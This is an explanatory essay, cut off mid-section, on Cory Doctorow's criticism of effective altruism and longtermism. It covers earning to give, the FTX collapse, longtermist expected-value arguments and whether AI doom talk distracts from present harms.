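# Cory Doctorow's criticism of effective altruism and longtermism

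## Who Doctorow is and what the criticism is aimed at

Cory Doctorow, a science fiction novelist and technology activist, criticizes effective altruism (EA), the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and careers can do the most good. He also criticizes longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. He mainly argues that these philosophies give the rich a moral excuse, and that fear of a future superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, distracts from the harm that AI systems and their owners do now. He has made these arguments piecemeal in blog posts, magazine columns, a podcast and a book, mostly between 2020 and 2026, and what he means by "effective altruist" varies between them.

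Doctorow wrote the young-adult novel *Little Brother*, writes the daily blog Pluralistic, and has spent about 25 years with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. He also coined "enshittification", a word for the decay of online platforms that the American Dialect Society and the Macquarie Dictionary both picked as word of the year, according to *Episode 306* of News Over Noise, a Penn State podcast. In *Enshittification* (2026), a podcast from the University of Utah's Tanner Humanities Center, Doctorow explained that a platform first treats its users well, then squeezes them to please business customers, then squeezes everybody. He blames lawmakers for letting competition, regulation and the other checks on large firms fall away, since greed is older than the internet and can't explain why platforms decayed when they did.

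This opposition to monopoly shapes how he reads everything else, including EA. In the Tanner Humanities Center interview, he describes how the American jurist Robert Bork persuaded courts and governments that a monopoly is usually a sign of an efficient company. Doctorow thinks Bork got both the economics and the history wrong, and cites what Senator John Sherman told the Senate about the 1890 antitrust act. He also argues that Bork's idea won anyway because people with billions at stake liked it, and he says much the same about EA. That sort of explanation can be right about why an idea spread without settling whether the idea is true. Doctorow also has the Senate record as evidence that Bork was wrong, but he only sometimes has a comparable second argument against effective altruists.

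### Effective altruism and the price of a life

The philosophical root of effective altruism is Peter Singer's 1972 article "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond and seeing a child drowning. Nearly everyone agrees that you should wade in, even though your clothes will get muddy. Singer concludes that if you can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, you ought to do it, however far away it is and whether or not other people could help. A donation to a competent aid charity can prevent a death, so he argues that people in rich countries ought to give far more than they do. Most critics object to the general principle, because it seems to require you to keep giving until you are nearly as poor as the people you are helping. Singer also offered a milder version, which lets you stop when giving more would mean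 sacrificing anything morally significant.

Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, turned this into an organisation. According to Crary (2026), *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, they founded Giving What We Can in 2009 and named the wider movement in 2011. Members of Giving What We Can pledge to give at least a tenth of their income to charities they have reason to think are effective.

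The "effective" in effective altruism refers to how much good a donation does per dollar. If an insecticide-treated bed net costs $5 to buy and deliver, and one net in every thousand prevents a child's death from malaria, then each death averted costs $5,000. Real estimates include many corrections, such as for nets that nobody hangs up, insecticide that fades, and nets that governments would have bought anyway. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that many effective altruists rely on, has generally estimated a few thousand dollars per death averted. The exact figure is uncertain, but the comparison with other charities is much more reliable, because plenty of them spend that sum with no measurable effect on anyone's survival.

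None of this involves AI, and a donor could stop here.

### Earning to give

Some effective altruists went further and argued for "earning to give", which means taking a high-paying job in order to donate much of the income. If $5,000 prevents a death, a banker who gives away $100,000 a year prevents twenty deaths a year, which may be more than the same person could prevent as an aid worker. MacAskill added that if you turn the bank down, it will hire somebody else, who will probably do the same work and donate less.

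That argument is strongest when the job is harmless. When the job does damage, the argument also depends on the claim that the damage would happen anyway, and people are not very reliable judges of that in their own careers. The best-known person to act on the argument was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022.

The journalist David Z. Morris thinks the trouble was there from the beginning. In *"Earn to Give" and the Ethics of Mediocrity*, he writes that the movement's devotion to measurement led "inexorably" from Singer's allegory to earning to give. That seems too strong, because Singer's principle concerns how much to give, not which job to take. A nurse can give a tenth of her salary to buy bed nets and still think that earning to give is a rationalisation for bankers.

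### Longtermism, and how the money reached AI

Longtermists believe that future people count as much as people alive now, that there may be enormously many of them, and that some things we do today affect whether they will live at all. The strong form of longtermism makes the far future the most important moral priority, while the weaker form makes it one of several.

The strong form of longtermism relies on an expected-value calculation. If an action lowers the chance of human extinction by Δp, and N people will live only if humanity survives, the action saves Δp × N lives in expectation. In a 2013 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom took 10<sup>16</sup> as a cautious value for N. Cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>-8</sup>, would then save a hundred million lives in expectation, more than any number of bed nets could. Critics reply that nobody can estimate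 a probability that small, so the result depends on who does the guessing. Others deny that a person who never comes to exist has lost anything.

Many longtermists came to rank advanced AI as the greatest existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), took up AI risk in the mid-2010s and granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Its money came mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, a connection unlikely to improve Doctorow's view of the movement.

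People can worry about AI without accepting longtermism. If N is only the eight billion people now alive, safety work that lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one in a thousand still saves eight million of them in expectation. It is fair to ask whether any safety work achieves that, but the answer depends on AI, not on the moral weight of the year 25,000. People can also hold some of these views without the others. Someone who funds malaria nets may find longtermism absurd, and someone who fears AI may never have thought about earning to give.

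Crary, a philosopher and a critic of the movement, argues that some of its founders moved in AI-risk circles from the start, which makes it harder to believe that a poverty movement turned to AI only later. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, partly to study the risks of human-level AI, and Ord was working with him by 2006. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, used the phrase "effective altruism" in a 2007 post, four years before Ord and MacAskill adopted the name. By 2009 Ord was active on one of Yudkowsky's blogs. These dates support the view that the movement's poverty and AI work share a social origin, but that origin doesn't make bed nets less effective, and donors can pay for them without believing anything about superintelligence.

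In 2019, the effective altruism movement, which Doctorow treats as an AI cult, spent over four times as much on global health as on risks from AI. Of roughly $416 million that year, about 44% went to global health and about 10% to risks from AI, according to a breakdown published in 2021 by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers charity. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, gives a similar total of over $400 million a year for EA-affiliated groups and acknowledges that the early focus was global poverty and factory farming. Todd's figures predate ChatGPT, and AI's share has probably risen since.

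Effective altruism's ties to the AI industry now worry people who take AI risk seriously. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI. Doctorow would share Williams's suspicion of the companies but reject nearly everything else in the argument, including the idea that there is a superintelligence to stop. The movement also has opponents in government. In September 2026 an X account linked to the US Department of War posted a picture of President Trump with the caption "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country", according to *P(doom)*, an article in the Imperial College student newspaper (Mathur, 2026).

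### Accelerationists and TESCREAL

Effective accelerationists, or e/acc, want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, with few restrictions. The name is a play on effective altruism. The writer Molly White notes in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that the movement has attracted powerful people in tech, including the investor Marc Andreessen. In *The real AI fight*, Doctorow (2023) presents the two camps as nearly identical, because both expect today's language models to grow into superintelligences.

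Doctorow sets up that contrast by defining effective altruists as "doomers" who believe that a language model could wake up and annihilate or enslave the human race. "AI doomer" is an informal and often dismissive name for someone who thinks advanced AI may destroy or enslave humanity. Many effective altruists do think so, but the definition leaves out those who donate to fight malaria or improve chicken welfare, and it includes people who fear AI but have no connection with the movement.

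The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the broader label TESCREAL in 2023 for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In his review of the astrophysicist Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, Doctorow (2025) uses the term loosely for the futurist beliefs that Becker attacks.

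The objection to the TESCREAL label is that its seven parts are not the same sort of thing. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay against the label in a magazine close to the EA movement, defines singularitarianism as the prediction that humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium term, longtermism as a claim about ethics, rationalism and effective altruism as communities, and cosmism as nearly a synonym for extropianism. Someone can accept one of these without accepting the others, and evidence against the prediction wouldn't undermine the ethical claim. Gebru and Torres can answer that they were describing a lineage with many of the same people in it, and Crary's dates support them on that. A lineage is a reason to ask who influenced whom, but it doesn't justify attributing to a Giving What We Can donor a plan to resurrect the dead inside a simulation, which is how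 Doctorow's review describes the original cosmism.

### Doctorow's own long-term thinking

Doctorow also uses the word "longtermism" in a different sense. *Marshmallow Longtermism* (Doctorow, 2024), a column for the science fiction magazine *Locus*, criticizes conservatives who praise patience, above all the fossil-fuel billionaire Charles Koch. The title comes from the Stanford experiment in which children could eat one marshmallow at once or wait fifteen minutes for two. Koch waited decades for investments in automation and political think tanks to pay off, while helping to delay action on climate change and leaving others with damage that grows daily. Doctorow objects that Koch cares about the future too selectively. The column never mentions effective altruism, and a longtermist could agree with most of it.

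Doctorow thinks the future matters as well as the present. In the Tanner Humanities Center podcast he says that technology policy, like climate policy, looks abstract and remote until it is too late to fix. He gives the example of IBM, which outspent the US government's antitrust lawyers every year for twelve years, and concludes that you have to act before a monopoly exists, because afterwards it may be too powerful to dislodge. People who worry about superintelligence reason the same way, and Doctorow (2026) grants in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* that some of them are "kindred spirits". He disagrees with them about whether superintelligence is coming. He was already calling himself an AI sceptic when *Full Employment* (Doctorow, 2020) appeared in *Locus*, more than two years before ChatGPT.

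### The texts

Doctorow sets out his views on AI most fully in his book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, which came out on 23 June 2026, according to *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a sympathetic but dissenting review. A "reverse centaur" is his term for a worker who serves as a machine's assistant. In August, Doctorow (2026) argued that investors need not believe in AI to back it, so long as they believe that bosses will buy it. He has also since accepted, in *On the sincerity of AI bosses* (2026), that some AI executives mean their warnings, and returned, in *Economic probabilities for our grandchildren* (2026), to the work that climate change will create.

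| Date | Text | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | *Full Employment* | *Locus* column on general AI, jobs and climate change |
| 27 November 2023 | *The real AI fight* | Blog post on effective altruists and accelerationists, after the OpenAI leadership crisis |
| 4 September 2024 | *Marshmallow Longtermism* | Blog version of a *Locus* column on the selective patience of the rich |
| 22 April 2025 | *More Everything Forever* | Review of Becker's book on Silicon Valley futurism |
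| 5 March 2026 | *Enshittification* | University of Utah podcast that turns to EA and longtermism near the end |
| 16 April 2026 | *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* | Blog post after a panel with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio |
| 23 June 2026 | *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* | Short book on how to criticise AI |
| 12 August 2026 | Pluralistic post | Remarks on why billionaires invest in AI |
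| 17 September 2026 | *On the sincerity of AI bosses* | Blog post on believers and cynics in AI companies |
| 3 October 2026 | *Economic probabilities for our grandchildren* | Blog post on climate work and full employment |

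## Whether these philosophies excuse great wealth

Doctorow makes his moral argument most fully near the end of the Tanner Humanities Center podcast, after the host, Matthew Potolsky, asks about tech workers who want to make as much money as possible before AI turns everyone else into serfs. Doctorow answers that nobody becomes a billionaire without inflicting misery on many people, and that billionaires can live with this only by deciding that those people's pain doesn't matter, which he calls "billionaire solipsism". He says effective altruists then gave the rich a moral justification in earning to give, which lets donations cancel the harm done in making the money. Longtermists, he says, went further and ranked a vast number of imagined future people above everyone alive today.

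### Do billionaires think other people are real?

The claim that every huge fortune requires mass misery is too strong. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created, and that consumers got most of the rest. But that is an average, and it doesn't excuse a monopolist. In the podcast, Doctorow describes apps that supply nurses to American hospitals and check each nurse's credit card debt in order to offer lower pay to those who most need the shift. His argument still matters if only some fortunes come from hurting people, because only those need an excuse.

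In *Zuckermuskian solopsism*, Doctorow (2025) gives two reasons why billionaires might stop seeing other people as real. The owner of a large online service sees users as totals on a dashboard. If he moves the "buy" button a few pixels, he can see that sales rose, but not that some customers regretted what they bought. He also has to hurt people to get rich, which is easier if he thinks of them as NPCs, the computer-controlled characters in video games. Elon Musk uses that word for people who disagree with him. This is mostly a guess about the minds of a few famous men, and Doctorow has no evidence about billionaires in general.

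Doctorow's point about solipsism also fits badly with what he says about earning to give. Someone who thinks other people aren't real has no reason to make up for hurting them. A billionaire who weighs his donations against the harm he has done accepts that his victims matter. Solipsism and earning to give are therefore competing excuses, and the same billionaire is unlikely to need both.

### Paying for harm with donations

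Doctorow says that earning to give would let you go to work "murdering millions of people", provided you saved billions with the money. At $5,000 per death averted, saving a billion people would cost $5 trillion, which nobody has, and malaria kills only about 600,000 people a year. Smaller versions of the trade are less absurd, since a fraudster who stole $1 billion and spent all of it on bed nets might prevent up to 200,000 deaths.

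The effective altruist career advice group 80,000 Hours has long told readers that taking a seriously harmful job is nearly always a mistake, even if the donations appear to outweigh the harm. MacAskill was more permissive in a 2014 paper, where he defended some morally controversial careers, arguing partly that somebody else would do the job anyway. So Doctorow didn't invent the idea of weighing harm against donations, but his version is much more extreme than anything the movement recommends.

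The best objection to offsetting harm with donations is that the donor helps different people from the ones he hurt. If a crypto exchange loses your savings, its owner doesn't repay you by saving a child in Malawi. Coda Story makes a similar point about FTX, that doing good depends on how you earn money as well as how you spend it.

An essay in The Philosopher goes further, arguing that nothing effective altruists achieve can offset the harm of an economic system that lets people get rich enough to be effective altruists. This argument is too broad, because if a dentist stopped donating to malaria charities, more children would die and the economic system would stay the same.

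Doctorow also overlooks how hard Singer's original argument is on the rich. Singer thinks a billionaire does something very wrong if he keeps a billion dollars he would never miss when giving it up could prevent 200,000 deaths. Effective altruism might excuse how someone made a fortune, but it does not excuse keeping it.

Crary makes a better version of the complaint about flattery, arguing that the search for calculable impact encourages extremely rich people to see themselves as the greatest altruists in history. They are right if you count only deaths averted. A nurse who gives $5,000 prevents one death and a billionaire who gives $1 billion prevents 200,000, but the nurse may have given up a holiday while the billionaire may not notice the loss. Asking everyone for a percentage of income, as Giving What We Can does, only partly accounts for this difference in sacrifice.

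Doctorow's strongest argument about rich donors doesn't require them to be callous. In *Billionaires are a danger to themselves and (especially) us*, Doctorow (2026) blames Bill Gates for pushing charter schools on poor districts, and for opposing patent waivers that would have let poor countries make cheaper drugs. He accepts that Gates sincerely wants to improve public health. His point is that rich people can surround themselves with flatterers, so nobody corrects their mistakes, and those mistakes affect millions. GiveWell publishes its reasoning so that outsiders can find errors in it, but no billionaire has to listen to GiveWell. (The "Peter Singer" whom Doctorow attacks in the same post is Paul Singer, a hedge-fund manager, and not the philosopher.)

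### Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX

McBain (2023) recounts in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the effective altruism delusion* that MacAskill suggested a career in finance to Bankman-Fried, then a student who wanted to do good. Bankman-Fried started earning to give in 2012, according to *Going Infinite* in the London Review of Books. *Defective Altruism*, published in Current Affairs in 2022, put his fortune at $22.5 billion. A web page explaining earning to give, quoted by Coda Story, praised him for planning to donate almost everything.

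His charitable Future Fund had MacAskill as an adviser and funded the movement itself. According to *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the fund committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, and about $7 million to fellowships, prizes and other work at organisations connected with MacAskill.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Bankman-Fried had secretly moved customers' money to his hedge fund, Alameda Research, and lost at least $1 billion of it, according to *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen*, a 2022 Vox essay by a writer sympathetic to the movement. A jury convicted him in November 2023. On 28 March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to pay $11 billion, as Truthdig notes in *The Grift Brothers*.

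In *Citizens United and the FTX meltdown*, published twelve days after the bankruptcy, Doctorow (2022) blamed campaign finance for the collapse. He writes that the Securities and Exchange Commission asked FTX about its business practices, and that eight members of Congress then told the agency to back off. Five of the eight had taken substantial contributions from Bankman-Fried, his employees or his businesses. Doctorow mocks Bankman-Fried's "esoteric ethical precepts" but doesn't name effective altruism. A year later, in *The real AI fight*, he attacked effective altruists by name, but over AI, and he didn't mention FTX. The argument that effective altruism caused the fraud comes from other critics.

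Morris makes that argument in his book *Stealing the Future*. According to Lawfare, he thinks greed and negligence mattered less than an "ends justify the means" hubris that Bankman-Fried learned from effective altruists. The philosopher Leif Wenar argues in *The Deaths of Effective Altruism* that someone who earns to give should maximise his wealth, and so will never spend money on auditors or a chief financial officer. Wenar's reasoning is weak because auditors cost little compared with the donations lost if the company collapses.

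Attitudes to risk provide a stronger link. Most people value their second million less than their first, so they avoid betting everything. Some effective altruists argued that donors should be bolder, because the thousandth life saved matters as much as the first. Bankman-Fried took this argument very far. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether he would repeatedly take an imaginary bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it. He was willing to keep playing. After ten rounds, the expected value is 22% higher than at the start, but the chance that anything is left is about 0.12%.

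That looks a lot like how Bankman-Fried ran FTX, but it doesn't show that he stole to pay for malaria nets. In his 2022 post, Doctorow quotes Bankman-Fried's later remark that ethics was a "dumb game we woke westerners play", and takes it as a confession that Bankman-Fried's effective altruism was all marketing. If it was, it helped him win people's trust, but it can't have been his reason for taking their money.

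The movement's written rules prohibited what Bankman-Fried did. After FTX collapsed in 2022, MacAskill wrote of his "utter rage" at him and pointed out that his own book *What We Owe the Future*, published that summer, includes an obligation to do no harm, according to The Philosopher. Incentives better explain why the movement's leaders didn't look harder at their biggest new donor. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had warned MacAskill and others about his conduct in 2018 and 2019, and that organisations MacAskill worked with later accepted Bankman-Fried's money. This criticism relies partly on hindsight. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *The Tragedy of SBF* that top crypto traders didn't foresee the collapse either, though they could have made fortunes by doing so. Most of those traders, however, hadn't heard the former colleagues' warnings.

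One adherent's misconduct doesn't refute a philosophy, especially when he broke its rules. *(Re-)Assessing Effective Altruism and Earning to Give After Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022), a post on the law blog Dorf on Law, concludes that Bankman-Fried's case gives no reason to doubt that people should think carefully about charity, but may give a reason to doubt earning to give. That seems right, because earning to give puts would-be donors in places where large frauds are possible, and the good they could do with the money appears to justify the fraud.

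### Multiplying by the future

In the podcast, Doctorow says longtermists expect 10<sup>53</sup> artificial humans to exist in ten thousand years, and believe that making each of them infinitesimally happier would be worth more than all the joy you could bring to everyone alive. For illustration, if each of the 10<sup>53</sup> gained 10<sup>-40</sup> of a unit of happiness, too little to notice, together they would gain 10<sup>13</sup> units. That is more than the 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> units produced by giving 1,000 units to each of 8 billion living people.

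Longtermists publish a different argument. In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", a working paper from Oxford, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suppose that $1 billion of spending on AI safety would lower the chance of a catastrophe that ends humanity's future by 0.001 percentage points, or 10<sup>-5</sup>. For the number of future lives at stake, their most restricted estimate is 10<sup>14</sup>, which is roughly what you get if humanity stays on Earth and lasts as long as a typical mammal species. The expected gain is then:

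10<sup>-5</sup> × 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>9</sup> lives

That is one life per dollar, against one per $5,000 for bed nets. Their main estimate of future lives is ten billion times larger.

This differs from Doctorow's version in important ways. Each person in the sum stands to gain or lose a whole life rather than a little extra happiness, so you can reject his example and still accept theirs. Their argument doesn't require artificial humans or anything close to 10<sup>53</sup> people, although Bostrom has published figures nearly that large. Their claim about what people ought to do covers only choices that break no serious moral constraint, which excludes stealing deposits. Only the strong form of longtermism ranks the future first.

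In his review of Becker's book, Doctorow says longtermists hold that "all the misery in the world today is worth it" if simulated people 10,000 years from now can be slightly happier. Greaves and MacAskill don't claim that, but they do argue that the next dollar does more good spent on the far future than on people alive today. A poor person today could reasonably see little practical difference between the two positions. In a passage that Ball (2023) reproduces in *Michael Lewis on Effective Altruists*, the journalist Michael Lewis wrote that the movement "turned its back on living people". The spending figures from 2019 don't support that, though they predate the Future Fund.

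The remaining objection concerns multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers. Suppose you had a 10<sup>-30</sup> chance of securing 10<sup>53</sup> future lives. The expected gain is 10<sup>23</sup> lives, so you should apparently take the chance even if you could instead save all 8 billion people alive today for certain. Almost nobody believes that. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, and Greaves and MacAskill treat it as a serious threat to their argument.

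One response is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, but it is hard to say where the cutoff should be. The chance that a seat belt saves your life on a short drive is well under one in a million, but wearing one still makes sense. A cutoff can also fail when many people could prevent a disaster together, because each of them could dismiss their own contribution as too small to count. Fanaticism is therefore a problem for nearly everyone who makes decisions under uncertainty, but longtermists run into it more often because the numbers they work with are so large. It is much less of a problem when the probability isn't tiny.

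### Flattering beliefs and science fiction

In his review of Becker, Doctorow also offers an explanation of why clever people believe such things. The novelist Upton Sinclair observed that people struggle to understand something when their pay depends on not understanding it. Doctorow takes from Becker the corollary that people easily believe whatever makes them feel good about themselves. He says longtermism lets selfish people feel good about being selfish.

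*Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, on the website of Georgetown's GISME, makes the same charge more carefully: "Whatever longtermism's intellectual merits", the philosophy lets tech billionaires fund pet projects while appearing scientific and humane. That qualification matters because a flattering belief can be true. People who would rather not give away a tenth of their income can also find it flattering to think that effective altruism is nonsense.

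Doctorow's other explanation is that longtermists have mistaken science fiction for prophecy. He writes science fiction himself, and describes it as something between a card trick and a consensual con game, in which the writer gives just enough detail to make you think the rest exists. No novelist has explained how to upload a mind to a computer, and he says the people who expect it to happen haven't either. An idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true, but he is right to ask for the missing mechanism. His objection is strongest against figures such as 10<sup>53</sup>, or the "24 heptillion" simulated people he mentions in the review, because those depend on running minds on computers. It doesn't apply to the figure of 10<sup>14</sup>, which counts ordinary people living on Earth.

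*The Heavy Price of Longtermism* in The New Republic describes how MacAskill fills three pages of *What We Owe the Future* with rows of the figure from a unisex bathroom sign, each representing 10 billion people. Numbers this large can persuade without much argument, and readers may forget to ask how anyone knows that these people will exist.

### Whose future counts

Doctorow still cares about the future. In *Marshmallow Longtermism*, his column on Charles Koch, he compares delay on climate change to a debt with compound interest, saying that putting off action saved billions and will cost trillions.

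He also uses the marshmallow experiment to attack the idea that the rich have earned the right to decide. Later researchers found that the children who ate the first marshmallow at once were more likely to come from poorer homes, where adults had often broken promises. Doctorow concludes that these children were acting rationally, and that those who waited showed trust more than patience. A longtermist could accept all this and reply that it is a reason to make institutions more trustworthy. A longtermist billionaire would find this harder to answer, because he is asking people to go without help now for a benefit that neither he nor they will live to verify.

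Longtermists and Doctorow also disagree about which disasters should take priority. Climate change could kill a great many people without ending humanity, so an expected-value calculation over all future lives can rank it below much less likely events that could end humanity. *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021) criticises longtermism on this ground and adds that the super-rich will suffer least from a warming planet.

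Doctorow worried about who sets the terms of such choices well before he wrote about effective altruism. His *Cold Equations and Moral Hazard* discusses Tom Godwin's 1954 story "The Cold Equations", in which a pilot has to throw a stowaway girl out of an airlock because his ship can't otherwise complete its journey. Doctorow objects to the usual moral, that physics doesn't care about your feelings, because Godwin chose the physics. The magazine's editor had sent back three drafts in which the pilot saved her. Doctorow also warns that if a lifeboat gives you the power to make everyone else obey, you may find it convenient for the ship to sink.

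Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, largely agreed with him and extended the point to philosophers. The trolley problem lets you only switch the trolley to another track or let it run on, and engineering students reliably try to jam the switch instead. The blog defends such cases as a way to reason clearly about principles, but doubts that they help much with everyday moral choices. The same doubt applies to a choice between bed nets and AI safety. A donor with $1 billion to spend does face that choice, but voters can also ask why one person has that much money and decide to tax it.

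## Whether fear of future AI hides present harms and helps sell AI

Legislators, reporters and voters have to choose between problems, as donors do, because their attention is limited. Doctorow argues that fear of superintelligence draws that attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. He adds that the same fear helps AI companies sell their products. Either claim could be true without the other. Newspaper stories about AI uprisings could crowd out coverage of present harms without helping to sell any software, and a frightening pitch could win over investors while voters kept worrying about their jobs.

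### "The real AI fight"

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 and took him back within five days. Many commentators treated the episode as a fight between effective altruists who wanted to slow AI down and accelerationists who wanted to speed it up, although the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Doctorow argued in *The real AI fight*, published on 27 November, that this was the wrong conflict to focus on.

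Doctorow says both camps believe superintelligence is coming. To people who don't believe this, he argues, the camps' disagreement over speed looks small compared with how far both are from the researchers who study what AI does to people today. He says both camps also plan to make money selling AI tools to corporations, so talk of godlike software is good advertising, which critics spread for free when they repeat it in horror.

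Doctorow illustrates the point with Red Jacket, the Seneca leader who told Christian missionaries that the disagreements among their sects counted against their claim to have the one true faith. The comparison is odd because Red Jacket thought those disagreements mattered, while Doctorow thinks the ones between the AI camps hardly matter.

Doctorow draws much of the post from other people. He takes the comparison of the two camps from Molly White's Citation Needed, along with her remark that their focus is "incredibly convenient" for those who profit from AI, because it distracts from biased algorithms, hidden low-paid labour and the erosion of artists' rights. White also notes that most people who care about responsible AI development are not effective altruists, which Doctorow leaves out. He credits Emily Bender, a computational linguist, with examples of reporters who repeat Altman's claims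 unchecked, and with the view that billionaires are paying to bring about the science fiction they grew up reading. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims and merely calls the result frightening.

Vinsel's term "criti-hype" fits a reporter who repeats a press release. Doctorow stretches it when he says the "AI safety" crowd markets its software as about to become self-aware. Many of those people have no software to sell, and some want governments to stop anyone from building it.

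Doctorow begins his own argument with two uses of automation. ProPublica reported in 2023 that a claims system at the American health insurer Cigna let its doctors reject claims in an average of 1.2 seconds each. Cigna disputed this account. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a small nonprofit to which Doctorow donates, used a language model to search the case files of the Innocence Project New Orleans for the names of officers and the part each played in a wrongful conviction. He says the nonprofit treats people as worthy of respect, while OpenAI and its competitors treat them as instruments. Cigna's system was much simpler than a language model, since it mostly checked whether a test matched a diagnosis. The harm came from this software, which supports Doctorow's view that who uses a machine, and on whom, matters more than how advanced it is.

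Doctorow also argues from materialism. He doesn't believe in souls, so he accepts that people might one day build something that thinks. But he says that because he is a materialist, he cares more about "the material lives of people today" than about hypothetical self-aware software. This uses "material" in two senses. Materialism about minds is the view that thinking is a physical process, which makes a thinking machine possible but has no bearing on how urgent it is. Caring about people's material lives means caring about their wages, health and safety, which a machine that killed them would also affect. To show that the hypothetical danger is less urgent, Doctorow would have to show that it is unlikely, distant or impossible to do anything about.

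### What Doctorow counts as good criticism

Two years later Doctorow explained more fully why companies exaggerate. Pluralistic's *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, the text of a lecture he gave at the University of Washington in December 2025, sets out the thesis of the book he published the following June. Investors pay more for a dollar of a company's earnings if they expect the company to grow. By his figures, they value a dollar of Amazon's earnings at $36 and a dollar of Target's at $10. If they stopped expecting Amazon to grow and valued it like Target, it would lose about 72% of its value. He argues that a company that already dominates its market therefore needs a new story about growth, and that AI is the latest one. In that story, your boss replaces you with AI, keeps half of your salary and pays the other half to the AI company. Doctorow thinks that the AI can't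 do your job but that a salesman can convince your boss it can.

Doctorow wants critics to do as much damage as possible to the most harmful parts of AI, so he thinks they should attack the promise that it will replace workers. He is scathing about AI safety advocates. "AI bosses love these weirdos", he says, because software that could destroy the world sounds as though it could make a lot of money. He also argues that banning AI from turning people into paperclips wouldn't cost companies any investment, since none of them expects to make money that way.

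The book calls the wider sales pitch "inevitabilism". According to The Tyee's *Cory Doctorow Predicts AI Bubble Will Burst* (2026), AI companies needed investors, governments and consumers to believe in a race, both among firms and between the United States and China. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety* explains that warnings of catastrophe assume AI will keep getting more powerful, which the companies also want their customers to believe. A summary from his British publisher, Verso's *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, goes further and calls tales of the robot apocalypse "a calculated attempt" to make AI seem powerful. The tales would be calculated only if the people telling them did not believe them, and Doctorow has since accepted that some AI executives mean what they say.

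The joke about paperclip income also misses what AI-safety campaigners ask for. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. A long pause would hit the growth that investors are paying for. But Doctorow said in Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026) that he doesn't think we need a moratorium on AI. He would hurt the companies in other ways, above all by bursting the investment bubble, but on this question the "weirdos" want something much more expensive for AI bosses than he does.

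His test for good criticism also excludes many present harms. In the lecture he calls deepfake pornography and election disinformation terrible, but says that eliminating them would reduce AI companies' expected income by an amount that "rounds to zero". By this test, a campaigner against deepfakes does no more to burst the bubble than a doomer does. That may be good advice for bringing down share prices, but a teenager whose classmates have made fake nude pictures of her has more reason to care about stopping deepfakes.

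In the Salon interview, Doctorow also accuses people who call AI inherently immoral of helping to sell it. He thinks they make an ordinary technology, mostly useful for plugins, sound extraordinary, which helps Altman raise money from Gulf investors. He compares them to critics who believed Mark Zuckerberg had built a mind-control ray. He argues that advertisers who hear that Facebook can turn your grandfather into a conspiracy theorist will conclude that it can also sell their products.

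The criti-hype argument explains well how criticism can backfire, but it depends on Facebook's powers being exaggerated. If Facebook could control minds, critics would have been right to say so, even if this helped its sales. Accusing someone of criti-hype therefore requires first showing that the claim they are repeating is inflated.

### Does doom talk make people care less about present harms?

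The best direct test comes from Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style. Everyone then rated various outcomes of AI.

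The frightening headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the smaller rise could easily be chance. These ratings should have fallen if talk of doom crowded out other worries. In the third study, participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

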